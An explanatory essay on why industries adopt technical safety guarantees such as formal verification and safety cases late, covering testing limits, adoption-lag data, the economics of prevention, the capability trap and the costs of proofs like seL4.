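# Why industries adopt technical safety guarantees late, and what drives their uptake in AI systems

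## What is a technical safety guarantee, and when is its adoption late?

A technical safety guarantee is a claim that a system will not fail in a stated way under stated assumptions, backed by evidence that others can check. The claim might be that a railway signalling system never lets two trains onto the same stretch of track, or that a flight-control computer fails less than once in a billion hours. Engineers can produce the evidence by running the system and counting failures, or by proving mathematically that a description of the system has the required property. They can also combine both in a documented argument.

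The computer scientists Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra developed techniques for producing this kind of mathematical evidence, by proving programs correct, from the 1960s onwards. Ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues still judged in *Formal Methods in Industry* (2024) that most software projects lack the discipline of other branches of engineering. They advocate these techniques and draw on their own experience, so their judgement is not a neutral measurement. Whether such a gap counts as lateness depends on what each kind of evidence can establish, what it costs, and when it became usable.

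### Specifications, tests and proofs

Every guarantee starts from a specification, a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. Software depends on its specification more than most machinery does, because a program does not wear out the way a bearing or cable does. Any fault in a program was there from the start, and the program is either correct or incorrect relative to its specification. Its failures appear random only because its inputs arrive in an unpredictable order.

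Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the specification. It can prove that a fault exists but never that faults are absent, because no tester can try every case in a sizeable system. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) mentions a fault in DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, that extensive design reviews, code reviews and testing had missed.

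Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive automated analysis to show that a system, or a model of it, meets its specification. In model checking, a software tool examines every state that a model of the system can reach, and either confirms that the model meets the specification or returns a step-by-step path to a violation. In deductive proof, a person derives the required property in logical steps, usually with theorem-proving software that checks them. This can work even for systems with infinitely many states. Both methods give a yes-or-no answer that covers all inputs, whereas testing checks only a sample of them.

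That answer holds only for the specification and the assumptions behind it. Bernardi and colleagues illustrate this by writing the textbook program for a factorial (the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to a given one) in the programming languages OCaml and Haskell, with almost identical text. For the factorial of 30, the Haskell program returns the right answer, which has 33 digits, while the OCaml program returns 458793068007522304, which has 18. OCaml stores ordinary whole numbers in a fixed amount of space and discards whatever does not fit. A proof that treated the numbers in the program as the unlimited whole numbers of mathematics would succeed for both programs, but it would not guarantee that the OCaml program returns the right answer.

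The specification can also be wrong, or mean different things to different people. In 2018 it emerged that some women in Britain had not received invitations to a final routine breast-cancer screening. According to the final report, as Bernardi and colleagues relate, the error arose because the national service specifications expressed age in one way and the underlying computer system defined it in another. Proving the code correct against either definition would not have removed the mismatch. For the same reason, ter Beek and colleagues present formal verification as a complement to testing. Tests on the real system, in its real surroundings, can expose a false assumption in the proof.

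### How far failure-free hours can go

Testing can also provide a statistical bound, which is an upper limit on the failure rate that the results support at a stated level of confidence. The simplest case, and the most important for safety, is a test with no failures.

Suppose that a system fails with an unknown probability p in each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely such a clean run becomes, and the conventional 95% bound is the value of p at which its chance has dropped to 5%:

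(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Cook (2010) derives it along these lines in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*. Drug-safety specialists also rely on it. As *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, if none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, the risk could still be as high as one in a thousand.

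If each hour of operation counts as one trial, a tester needs about 3,000 failure-free hours, or four months, to support a failure rate of one in a thousand hours. A rate of one in a billion hours requires about 3 billion failure-free hours, which is some 340,000 years on a single machine, or 340 years on a thousand machines running day and night. The calculation also assumes that the test conditions match those of real service and that nobody changes the software during the test. A repair produces a new program, so strictly the count of failure-free hours starts again.

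*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993), is the classic statement of the argument that testing cannot demonstrate such low failure rates. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission, a target ten times stricter per hour than the one above. They calculated the expected time to a single failure, whereas the rule of three gives a 95% bound, and got about 10 billion hours. That is 1.14 million years with one unit on test, or 114,000 years with ten, which they took to be about as many as a project could usually afford.

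Butler and Finelli then examined the shortcuts. As programmers find and repair faults, the failure rate falls, and a reliability growth model fits a curve to that fall and extends it. They fitted such curves for six experimental programs. Even if the curve held perfectly, finding the last fault before reaching the target failure rate would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

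Redundancy looks more promising, but its estimated reliability depends on failures being independent. Separate teams write three versions of a program from one specification, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But people given the same problem tend to make mistakes in the same places. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more coincident errors than independence predicts. Testing also can't confirm independence at the very low failure rates that matter. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably show no such failure, and the tester may wrongly conclude that it never happens.

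The one exception is a system that receives a single input a day in use but takes only a tenth of a second to test on each input. It would need little more than a year of testing to meet the same target. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so the exception does not help the people who build them.

Later specialists have largely agreed. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that only relatively modest reliability claims can be scientifically justified. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, its drafters acknowledge that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

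Formal verification is not automatically the better choice. A proof does not give a failure rate, because it does not show how often its assumptions fail in service. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments can compare formal verification with redundancy only for systems that fail fairly often. For the most reliable systems, the choice has to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiment.

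### Safety cases

Since no single kind of evidence is enough, several industries require developers to assemble their evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The argument breaks a broad claim ("this reactor is safe to run at this site") into narrower ones and supports each with a test result, a proof, an analysis or an operating record. Outsiders can then see which assumption the argument depends on most and dispute it.

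A safety case generates no evidence of its own, so it is only as good as what goes into it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date its formal introduction in Britain to 1965, in the nuclear industry, and note that AI developers now refer to it in their safety policies. They stress that a proper case begins with development and continues until the system is retired. Otherwise it can become what engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

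### Measuring the delay

Adoption lag is the time from the point at which a technique works to the point at which its use becomes usual or compulsory in an industry. Measuring it takes three dates:

- demonstration, when someone shows that the technique works on a problem of realistic size;
- first industrial use, when a company relies on it for a real product;
- general use, when most of those who could use the technique do so, or when a regulator requires it.

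The adoption lag is the time from a technique's demonstration to its general use. A long wait before the first industrial use suggests a problem with the technique, while a long wait after it suggests a problem with the industry. People often count from the first published idea instead, which adds years in which nobody could have adopted the technique.

Some delay before a new technology is widely used is normal. In 1985 the computer scientists Samuel Redwine and William Riddle traced a range of software technologies through six phases, from basic research to popularization, with milestones in the last phase at 40% and 70% of potential users. *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security* (Locklear, 2019) summarizes their method and results. The technologies typically took 15 to 20 years to reach widespread use, with an average of 17 and a range of 11 to 23. Only about 7.5 of the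 17 years came after the technology had been developed, so more than half of the average delay passed before there was a finished product to adopt. *Software's Chronic Crisis*, a 1994 Scientific American article, gives a similar overall figure of 18 years.

A lag of seven or eight years from a working technique to common use is therefore normal in software, so a lag of thirty needs explaining. This benchmark is rough because it rests on a small set of technologies from one field, and an average time to popularization can include only technologies that became popular. Formal verification had not done so by 1985, when Redwine and Riddle placed it in the fifth phase, with users outside the groups that developed it but no wide following.

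### Three reasons for a long lag

A technique may spread slowly because it is not ready. The theory may exist, but the tools may be too slow, handle only toy examples or need their inventors' help. Redwine and Riddle found that some technologies failed to spread when certain conditions were missing, including thorough development of the idea, adaptability to different users, and training with plenty of examples. When these are missing, it is sensible to wait, and the remaining work is for researchers rather than managers.

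A technique may also be ready but not worth its cost. If it lowers the chance of a billion-dollar accident by one in a thousand, it is worth up to a million dollars. For a product whose failures are cheap and easy to repair, proof may never be worth its extra cost over ordinary testing. Cost also depends on timing. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is tractable only if the system's design suits formal methods. A company that considers proof after the design is complete may correctly find it too expensive, even though it could have afforded it earlier.

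Finally, a technique may be worth using and still go unused. Redwine and Riddle's list of things that slow adoption includes contracts that give suppliers no reason to change, and practitioners who feel threatened by new ways of doing what they already do competently. Larry Druffel, then director of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, complained in *Software's Chronic Crisis* that the industry did not uniformly apply even its well-known best practice. Only this kind of delay is a failure to act. A long lag alone is not evidence of such a failure; one must also show that the technique was usable and worth using, given what people knew at the time.

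Showing this is difficult, partly because the answer depends on whose costs count. A measure can be a good investment for society, including the passengers, even if it is a poor one for the manufacturer that pays for it. The benefit is also hard to observe. Bernardi and colleagues point out that when verification finds a fault, engineers correct it, so the failure never happens and almost nothing remains to measure. For the rarest failures, a company would need thousands of years of operation to measure its failure rate, so it cannot learn from experience in any useful time how much a new technique has lowered that rate.

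## Why do organisations put off measures that prevent rare failures?

Suppose a company can pay $2 million a year for a safety guarantee that rules out one particular failure its product might otherwise have. That failure would cost the company $50 million and everyone together, including the company, $500 million. The figures are illustrative, but they show how a company might not buy a measure that is well worth having overall.

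A guarantee pays for itself when it costs less than the average yearly loss it prevents, which is the yearly probability of the failure multiplied by its cost. Suppose the guarantee costs $2 million a year and the failure would cost the company $50 million and society as a whole $500 million. The guarantee breaks even for the company at a yearly failure probability of 4%, and for society at 0.4%. If the true probability is 1%, the company would spend $2 million a year to avoid an average loss of $500,000, so it declines for a sound financial reason. Society would avoid an average loss of $5 million for the same $2 million. If the guarantee prevented only half of the failures, both break-even probabilities would double and the tenfold gap would remain.

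### Costs that fall on other people

Economists call the other $450 million an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker. The law can shift this cost back to the company by making it compensate its victims. Full compensation would lower the company's break-even point to 0.4%. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, a limit that Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed in the 1980s as the judgment-proof problem. Suppose the company in the example has assets of $50 million. Even if a court awards the victims everything they lost, the company can pay only $50 million before it goes bankrupt, so its break-even point stays at 4%. For a start-up with assets of $10 million, it would be 20%.

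The cap on a company's losses also distorts its choice between precautions. An emergency shutdown system that reduced the damage from an accident from $500 million to $100 million would save society $400 million but save the company nothing, because either amount would bankrupt it. Insurance could restore the incentive if the premium depended on the company's precautions, but a company with little to lose has little reason to insure against damages it would never pay.

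Customers could close part of the gap by paying more for a safer product, if they can recognise one. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained what happens when they can't, with used cars as the example. The owner knows whether a car is bad (a "lemon" in American slang) but buyers don't, so they offer the price of an average car. At that price, owners of good cars prefer to keep them, which lowers the average quality and then the price. Sales that would have suited both sides never take place.

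The same reasoning applies to a safety feature that a manufacturer can leave out. Suppose a product with a guarantee costs $80 to make and customers would pay $100 for it, while one without a guarantee costs $65 and they would pay $70. The guaranteed product is worth $20 more to customers than it costs to make, and the other is worth only $5 more. But if customers can't tell the two apart, both sell at the same price, and each manufacturer can save $15 per unit by dropping the guarantee. Once all of them have done so, the price is $70 and nobody offers the product that customers would have preferred.

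The obvious remedy is evidence that outsiders can check. Lecture notes from MIT pair Akerlof's result with a rough inverse, the "full disclosure principle". When sellers can prove their quality cheaply, those with good products do so, and buyers assume the worst about the rest. Safety guarantees can work this way only if the buyer, or someone the buyer trusts, can judge the evidence. A mathematical proof that only a few specialists can follow does not help most customers judge a product.

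### Rewards that nobody sees

Externalities, bankruptcy and hidden quality explain why a company turns down a measure that would lose it money. Companies also neglect measures that would save them money. The sociologist Everett Rogers partly explained this in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1983), which defines a preventive innovation as a new idea that someone adopts to avoid a possible unwanted event. His examples include seat belts, insurance, inoculation and soil conservation.

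Rogers found that an innovation's relative advantage, meaning how much better it seems than what it replaces, is one of the best predictors of how fast it spreads. People give more weight to an advantage they can enjoy soon. The reward for prevention comes at an unknown time and is hard to see, so other potential adopters have nothing to copy. In *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, Rogers (2002) again gave delayed rewards as one reason for slow uptake. However, most of the studies behind his general finding on relative advantage were surveys of American commercial farmers, so applying it to large organisations requires some extrapolation.

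Rogers's best-known historical case is scurvy, which killed more sailors on early long voyages than warfare or accidents did. In his account (Rogers, 2003), Captain James Lancaster gave lemon juice to the crew of one of his four ships in 1601. Those men stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 on the other three ships had died by the halfway point. In 1747 the naval physician James Lind compared citrus fruit with five other remedies and also found citrus effective. The Royal Navy adopted citrus in 1795, 194 years after Lancaster's voyage, and the Board of Trade adopted it for merchant ships in 1865, 264 years after the voyage.

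Yet scurvy was common and easy to see, so delayed and invisible rewards can hardly explain most of that lag. Rogers points instead to rival remedies that had their own supporters, and to Lind's lack of standing in naval medicine. Captain Cook's reports from the Pacific also did not support citrus. The navy readily adopted new ships and guns in the same period, so a general dislike of novelty is an unlikely explanation.

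There is also evidence that a preventive purpose can attract people. Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen (2023), in *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations*, surveyed 284 people in Finland about renting a solar panel or signing a solar electricity contract. The preventive side of solar power, its contribution to limiting climate change, raised people's intention to adopt more than any other factor measured. The researchers had expected it to lower that intention. A related dissertation, Kuperstein Blasco (2023), *Exploring the Preventive Quality of Innovations in Adoption and Adoption Intention*, reaches the same conclusion while accepting that the benefits are delayed and hard to observe.

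The Finnish survey recorded what people said they would do, and it reached them through an electricity company's website, which probably attracted those already interested. A household that rents a panel also gets a credit on its bill and may feel that it is doing some good, while a maintenance manager who prevents an explosion gets neither benefit. The result is evidence against the idea that people dislike prevention as such, but it does not show how they behave when prevention competes with a deadline.

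When a measure's benefits are delayed, an immediate reward can speed up its adoption. Rogers concluded from family-planning programmes that incentives have this effect, but that people who adopt partly for the payment have less reason to continue. This suggests that a company rewarded for adopting a safety measure might obtain the certificate and neglect the practice it certifies.

### The capability trap

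Inside an organisation, prevention and production compete for the same hours. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes how prevention loses out to production. Repenning and Sterman carried out more than a dozen case studies over a decade, in industries including chemicals, cars and semiconductors, to find out why so few improvement programmes succeed when the techniques are sound and easy to learn about. One study they cite found well-developed quality programmes at fewer than 10% of the thousand largest American companies, although other research had shown that companies that used such programmes seriously outperformed their competitors.

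They explain this with a set of feedback loops. Output depends on the hours people work and on capability, the amount each hour produces. Maintenance, training and removing root causes build capability, and without them it decays.

When output falls short of the target, managers can press people to work longer or faster, which Repenning and Sterman call the Work Harder loop. This closes the gap at once, but only for as long as the extra effort lasts. In the Work Smarter loop, managers instead have people improve the process, which makes every later hour more productive. The improvement may fail, and if it succeeds, it takes a few months for simple machinery and can take several years for a complicated process like product development.

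The Reinvestment loop links production work and improvement work, because both draw on the same limited hours. Once people have given up their breaks and evenings, any further production work takes time from improvement. Capability then declines, output falls further behind, and managers press people to work even harder. The loop can also build capability, with each improvement freeing time for the next, but in most of the organisations that Repenning and Sterman studied it eroded capability.

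The Shortcuts loop helps explain why organisations put off preventive work. A supervisor who skips scheduled maintenance gains production time immediately, and the decision looks right while the machines keep running. When they eventually break down, the supervisor needs another shortcut to make up for the lost output. This cycle, in which time spent on urgent problems displaces the work that would have prevented them, is called the capability trap. Escaping it is unpleasant because time spent on improvement lowers output before raising it.

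Managers in the trap also tend to misread what is happening. In Repenning and Sterman's example, production needs six more hours a week from each worker, so the manager applies pressure. The workers find two hours by cutting breaks and four by dropping training and maintenance. The manager sees six extra hours, concludes that people had been slacking, and overestimates what pressure can achieve by a factor of three. When capability later declines, the cause lies months in the past, so the manager blames the workers again. Promotions reinforce the pattern, because people who rescue a failing project get noticed. An engineer at a car company complained that people who prevent failures don't get the same notice, and the article takes its title from that complaint.

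In 1991, the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance than the industry leaders, relative to the value of its plants, while its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. Years of cost-cutting had reduced planned maintenance, so breakdowns had increased, and mechanics were too busy with repairs to prevent further breakdowns. A team inside the company simulated this cycle and turned the simulation into a game that showed staff, in a few hours, how costs rise before they fall when a plant increases planned maintenance. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that joined the programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not join.

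BP's refinery at Lima, Ohio, adopted the same approach in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, as the game had taught managers to expect. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents fell to a quarter of their earlier level.

These effects are large, but the evidence is limited. Repenning and Sterman do not report that Du Pont assigned plants to the programme at random, so the plants that joined may have had better managers from the start. The Lima figures come from conference papers about the programme and personal communication. Pumps also fail often. When one breaks every year, staff can see within a year or two that maintenance is working. If a failure might occur once in a century, they would see the initial cost but no sign of a benefit, so the trap should be harder to escape, though these studies did not test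 that.

### Why neglect so rarely ends in disaster

Managers keep skimping on prevention because it doesn't reliably cause damage. *Making the Numbers?* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson, 2014) tries to explain why. It cites a survey in which 78% of managers admitted to giving up some long-term value for smoother earnings. Case studies link this practice to decline and accidents, but most large statistical studies find that companies that meet their earnings targets do well.

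They reconcile the two with a mathematical model in which capability C changes over time as

dC/dt = ρe − C/τ

Here e is the effort that goes into maintaining capability, ρ is how productive that effort is, and τ is how long capability lasts on average without upkeep. The rest of the company's effort goes into earning revenue now. When revenue drops below what investors expect, managers move effort from capability to revenue, and γ measures how strongly they react.

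Capability always recovers if γ is 1 or less, but above 1 the company has a tipping threshold. As long as capability stays above that threshold, a company that diverts effort in a bad year gets steadier revenue, recovers afterwards, and loses almost nothing by doing so. Once capability drops below the threshold, revenue falls, managers divert still more effort to restore revenue, and capability falls further until the company collapses.

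Rahmandad and his co-authors simulated a company with γ at 1.5. When outside conditions cut its revenue by 25%, the company shifted effort and recovered. With a 30% cut, the early months looked much the same, but capability fell below the threshold and the company failed. A manager who had survived the milder downturn would have had good reason to shift effort again, perhaps more aggressively, and no way to tell from that experience how close the threshold was.

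They then ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of γ and volatility in demand. Companies with γ at 1 or below never failed, but most of those with γ above about 1.5 failed when demand was volatile. The short-termist companies that survived had smoother revenue than more patient companies, and many had above-average returns because of long runs of good luck, so anyone who looked only at survivors would conclude that neglect is profitable.

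The 25% and 30% come from a simulation and depend on the values that Rahmandad and colleagues chose. The simulated collapse is also commercial, whereas an accident can destroy a company that is still profitable. To connect the model to safety, they rely on accident investigations, which have often found long periods of inadequate spending on training and equipment beforehand. One example is the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people and which investigators connected with the company's short-term outlook. But investigators study plants that had accidents and seldom count the equally neglected plants that did not, and the model implies that there could be many.

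### What one failure changes

Managers learn things from a failure that they can't learn from years without one, but how much they learn depends on how sure they were of the risk beforehand. Suppose two companies face the choice described at the start of this section, and both put the yearly probability of failure at 1%. The first is confident in that figure, while the second is mostly guessing.

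Statisticians can express an estimate and the confidence behind it together as a Beta prior, written Beta(*a*, *b*). It treats the company's opinion as an imaginary record of *a* failures and *b* clean years. The estimated probability of failure is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each real year with a failure adds one to *a*, and each clean year adds one to *b*. The confident company has the prior Beta(1, 99), equivalent to one failure in a hundred years. The unsure company has Beta(0.1, 9.9), equivalent to a tenth of a failure in ten years. Both priors give an estimate of 1%, but the second has a tenth of the weight, so real events change it much more. Both companies then have ten clean years, followed by a failure in the eleventh.

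| | Confident company | Unsure company |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1/100 = 1% | 0.1/10 = 1% |
| After ten clean years | 1/110 = 0.9% | 0.1/20 = 0.5% |
| After the failure | 2/111 = 1.8% | 1.1/21 = 5.2% |

The unsure company's estimate is now above its break-even point of 4%, so it buys the guarantee. The confident company still declines. Its estimate would rise above 4% only if failures also occurred in each of the next three years.

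Both companies are being reasonable. An operator with records from a hundred similar plants has good reason to be very confident, while the maker of a new design has much less. As with failure-free testing, ten years without a failure is only weak evidence of safety, because a company with a 4% chance of failure each year would still have about a two in three chance of going ten years without one.

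A failure can also make the next one more costly, because courts, customers and regulators may forgive a first accident and punish a second. If the next failure would cost the company three times as much, or $150 million, its break-even point falls to 2/150, or 1.3%, and both companies adopt the guarantee, even though the confident one has barely changed its estimate of the risk. An outside observer could not tell which company had revised its view of the danger and which was only afraid of the consequences.

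Both estimates were above 0.4% in each of the ten years before the failure, so by the companies' own figures, the guarantee was worth its cost to society from the start. But it took an accident to make the guarantee worth buying for the companies themselves.

A company may also cancel a guarantee after buying it. Suppose that the loss stays at $50 million and that the unsure company, having bought the guarantee, still treats each year without a failure as evidence of lower risk. After seven such years its estimate is back below 4%, and it cancels. This is a mistake, because the guarantee prevented failures in those years, so they aren't evidence about the risk without it. But a finance director who sees seven years without a failure and a bill for $14 million may find the case for cancelling hard to resist.

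### When it makes sense to wait

Some delay is justified, and in many fields the first adopters act accordingly by starting on a small scale. Rogers describes a new antibiotic, which researchers called gammanym, that American doctors prescribed to an average of 1.5 patients if they started in its first two months and 2.7 if they started between the fifth and eighth months. Iowa farmers who tried hybrid corn before 1939 initially planted it on 15% of their corn acreage, compared with 90% for those who began in 1941 or 1942. The early users had read the scientific evaluations but still wanted to see for themselves, while later users could rely on what their neighbours had learned.

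A company that waits can learn from earlier adopters what a guarantee costs and how much it disrupts the work. It will learn much less about how many rare failures the guarantee prevents, because the earlier adopters may not have seen one either. Waiting also depends on another company going first, and each company has a reason to leave that to others, because the first adopters pay for the guarantee while everyone benefits from what they learn.

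A guarantee from an immature technique may not hold. If the guarantee in the example has only a one in five chance of holding, it prevents a fifth of the expected loss, and the risk at which society breaks even rises from 0.4% to 2%. If the true risk is 1%, society would then do better to spend the money on ordinary testing or on research into the technique.

Delaying a technique that already works can be justified if it is improving fast. Suppose the guarantee requires a one-off investment of $12 million on top of the yearly $2 million, and better tools will halve that investment next year. At a 1% risk, a year of protection is worth $5 million to society and costs $2 million to run, so waiting a year gives up $3 million and saves $6 million. If the better tools were three years away, waiting would give up $9 million to save the same $6 million, and society should adopt now. It should also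 adopt now if the risk were 2%, because waiting even one year would give up $8 million. The argument for waiting is weakest where failures are most likely or most harmful. If better tools are repeatedly expected within a year but don't arrive, each further year of waiting can look sensible even when the total delay can no longer be justified.

By this standard, the Royal Navy had some excuse before 1747, when several remedies for scurvy had supporters and few people had compared them. Its excuse was weaker after Lind's trial. The Lima refinery had no excuse, because staff had known for eight years how to stop the plant from burning off butane, and most of the equipment was already on site. They put the job off because they believed they had no time. When a team finally did it, the work took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year.

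## What keeps engineers from using formal verification?

Engineers who do without formal verification may have better reasons than the Lima refinery had for putting off a cheap repair that its staff understood, because a proof can cost far more than the program it covers. Researchers have asked engineers why they don't use it since the early 1990s, and the answers have changed little, although the tools have improved greatly.

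### What practitioners report

Most people who have used formal methods, the mathematical techniques that include formal verification, think their products improved. In *Verification and Formal Methods*, Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues (2009) surveyed people who had worked on industrial projects known to have used these methods. The full survey covers 62 projects. In a draft based on 54 of them, 92% reported better quality and none reported worse. On cost, 4% reported a saving, 6% reported an increase, and 90% gave no view. An engineer who needs a financial argument for formal methods will find almost none in these results. Woodcock and his co-authors also call the sample highly biased.

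Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, surveyed a wider group with an online questionnaire. They advertised it in LinkedIn groups, mailing lists and similar channels between August 2017 and March 2019, and received 216 responses. Participants rated seven obstacles as no issue, a moderate challenge or a tough one. Scalability, meaning whether the methods can handle large systems, was rated toughest, followed by skills and education. Practitioners worried more about scalability than did people who had only encountered formal methods in a course or laboratory. Most respondents seemed to find the methods useful but hard to use, and those who planned to use them less complained most about the tools.

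*A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann et al., 2023) surveyed 41 automotive engineers at Bosch, all with some background in formal methods. Thirty-four judged the methods usable in real development, but 13 of these answered only "probably", while 10 answered "very probably" and 11 "definitely". Thirty of the 41 found it at least slightly hard to spot inconsistencies in a formal specification.

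Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025), in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, interviewed 30 people for about an hour each and analysed 29 of the interviews. They asked only about deductive proof, the most demanding kind of formal verification. Nineteen interviewees said the expertise that deductive proof requires holds back adoption. Ten raised costs and benefits as a barrier, and one of them called verification "ridiculously expensive". Eleven said that verification is feasible only when the requirements are well defined, or that it is of little use when they are unclear.

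Twelve interviewees brought up proof maintenance. When programmers change a program, someone has to update its proof, and eight interviewees described proofs that stop working after a small edit. This makes it hard for managers to decide when to start verification. Interviewees recommended starting early, because programmers can then write code that is easier to prove correct, but early code also changes the most.

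### What surveys of obstacles can show

All four studies drew mainly on people who already knew formal methods. Gleirscher and Marmsoler estimate that only 1–2% of the people they reached replied, and 17 of the 30 people whom Brugger and colleagues interviewed help to develop the tools they use. Oliveira, Mendes and Carreira (2025), in *What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?*, analyzed 1,420 questions that programmers had posted on the website Stack Overflow and surveyed 31 practitioners. They too found steep learning curves and poor usability. But people who ask for help with a proof have already decided to attempt one. None of the four samples includes managers who never considered formal verification or who quickly rejected it.

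Survey answers also depend on which obstacles the researchers list. Gleirscher and Marmsoler asked about seven obstacles but not cost, so their ranking leaves it out. Several respondents added cost themselves, along with poor fit with existing processes and doubts about the evidence for any benefit.

The difficulty of proof maintenance depends heavily on the technique. Respondents to the online survey rated it the least worrying of seven obstacles, but it was a major barrier in the 2025 interviews. The survey covered every kind of formal method, including model checking, which engineers can often just rerun after a change. Users of theorem provers were one of the two groups of respondents most likely to rate maintenance as tough. The two studies therefore conflict much less than their main results suggest.

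Even an accurate list of complaints does not show what would change behaviour. Engineers may say that they lack training when the underlying reason is that their manager sees no return on it. Gleirscher and Marmsoler found that regulators were only a minor motive for their respondents, but also point out that safety standards did not require formal methods even at the most demanding levels, so this finding does not show what effect a requirement would have.

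The Bosch researchers tested a remedy on a small scale, which is more informative than asking engineers about obstacles. When a model checker finds a violation, it returns the path that led there, which can be hard to interpret. The researchers built a tool that translates this path into an explanation of which requirements and components conflict. Thirteen engineers worked first with the raw output for an airbag system and then with the explanations for a power-steering system. Most found the explanations quicker and easier to understand. There was no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, and the researchers did not check whether the engineers used model checking more afterwards.

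The surveys are most convincing about where users get stuck, because studies with different methods and samples all found that formal verification takes skills most engineers don't have. A completed proof is a better source for how much skilled work verification takes.

### The price of a proof

The best-documented case is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can do. Gerwin Klein and colleagues published its proof in 2009. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly. The proof that the C code meets its specification is about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines of proof for each line of C.

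Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20. Nine of those went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse, leaving 11 for seL4 itself. The team estimated that proving a similar kernel would take them about six person-years. Woodcock and colleagues report a steeper fall at Rockwell Collins, an American avionics company. When its engineers verified a second microprocessor, the cost per instruction dropped by almost a factor of ten for the 54 instructions they proved correct. The techniques from the first project did not work on the more complex of the chip's 80 instructions.

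The seL4 proof exposed 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 that earlier use and testing had found. The guarantee still depended on assumptions, including that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware worked correctly.

Whether such a proof is worth buying depends largely on how many products share it. At an illustrative $200,000 per person-year, six person-years cost $1.2 million. That is a lot for one product, but only $1,200 each for a thousand products that run the same kernel. Frequent changes to the code raise the cost again. The best candidate is a small component that many products use and programmers seldom change, and the practitioners whom Brugger and colleagues interviewed recommended much the same. Most software changes too often or has too few users to qualify, so its makers may be right to go without a proof. Eight interviewees hoped that AI would change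 this by writing specifications and proofs.

### Why the specification is often the hard part

Even if proofs took less work, engineers would still have to decide what to prove. An engineer verifying a routine that sorts a list of numbers might specify that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification and would pass verification. The engineer could then add that the output must contain each number exactly as many times as the input does. Together, the two conditions fully determine the output.

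A specification that only requires a routine to sort customer records by surname does not determine which of two customers called Smith should come first, yet another program may depend on their staying in their original order. Even so, sorting is unusually easy to specify, because everyone roughly agrees on what it means. There is no such agreement on what an online shop should do when a customer cancels an order after half of it has shipped.

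One interviewee in the 2025 study said the bottleneck was getting the intent out of a person's head and into writing. Others struggled to find a specification strong enough to be worth proving but weak enough to prove. Checking the specification is also difficult, because a person has to compare it with what the users want, and one interviewee said specifications are harder to understand than code.

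In a survey at Bosch, a verification expert said that writing the model and specifications for one project took a couple of hours, and the model checker then needed only seconds. Another engineer doubted that simpler notation would help, reasoning that anyone who can specify a formal model can also manage the notation. A third respondent said that only a few engineers at the company want to write formal specifications.

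Mistakes in a specification can go unnoticed until someone attempts the proof. The first stage of the seL4 proof compared a high-level specification with a more detailed one, and led the team to make about 300 changes to the high-level specification and 200 to the detailed one. Roughly half of these changes corrected faults in the design or its algorithms, and the rest made the proof easier.

Writing a formal specification is easier when an industry has already written down what it wants. In the 1980s the British chip-maker Inmos built a processor unit for floating-point arithmetic, the usual way for computers to handle fractions and very large numbers. Inmos could start from an international standard, but translating it into formal notation still exposed ambiguities, such as whether the chip should signal an error when it rounds a tiny result up to the smallest positive number it can represent.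 The formal development nevertheless finished at least three months ahead of a conventional one that Inmos ran alongside it. In another project that Woodcock and colleagues surveyed, a participant attributed most of the extra cost to the lack of a precise, complete description of what the software should do. The description would have been lacking without formal methods too, but an ordinary project can leave programmers to fill the gaps as they work.

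### The dispute over what a proof establishes

Some computer scientists doubted that proofs of programs deserved much trust, even if they were practical to produce. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made the best-known case in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, explain it to colleagues, look for mistakes and use the result in their own work. This process often exposes errors. In their view, proofs about programs are long and dull and interest almost nobody, so they never go through this process and do not earn the same confidence.

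They also rejected the idea that success with small programs would carry over to large ones. A sorting routine has a short, elegant specification, while a real system has a long, untidy one that keeps changing. Requirements also start out informal, so at least one step in turning them into a formal specification must be informal, and no proof can cover that step.

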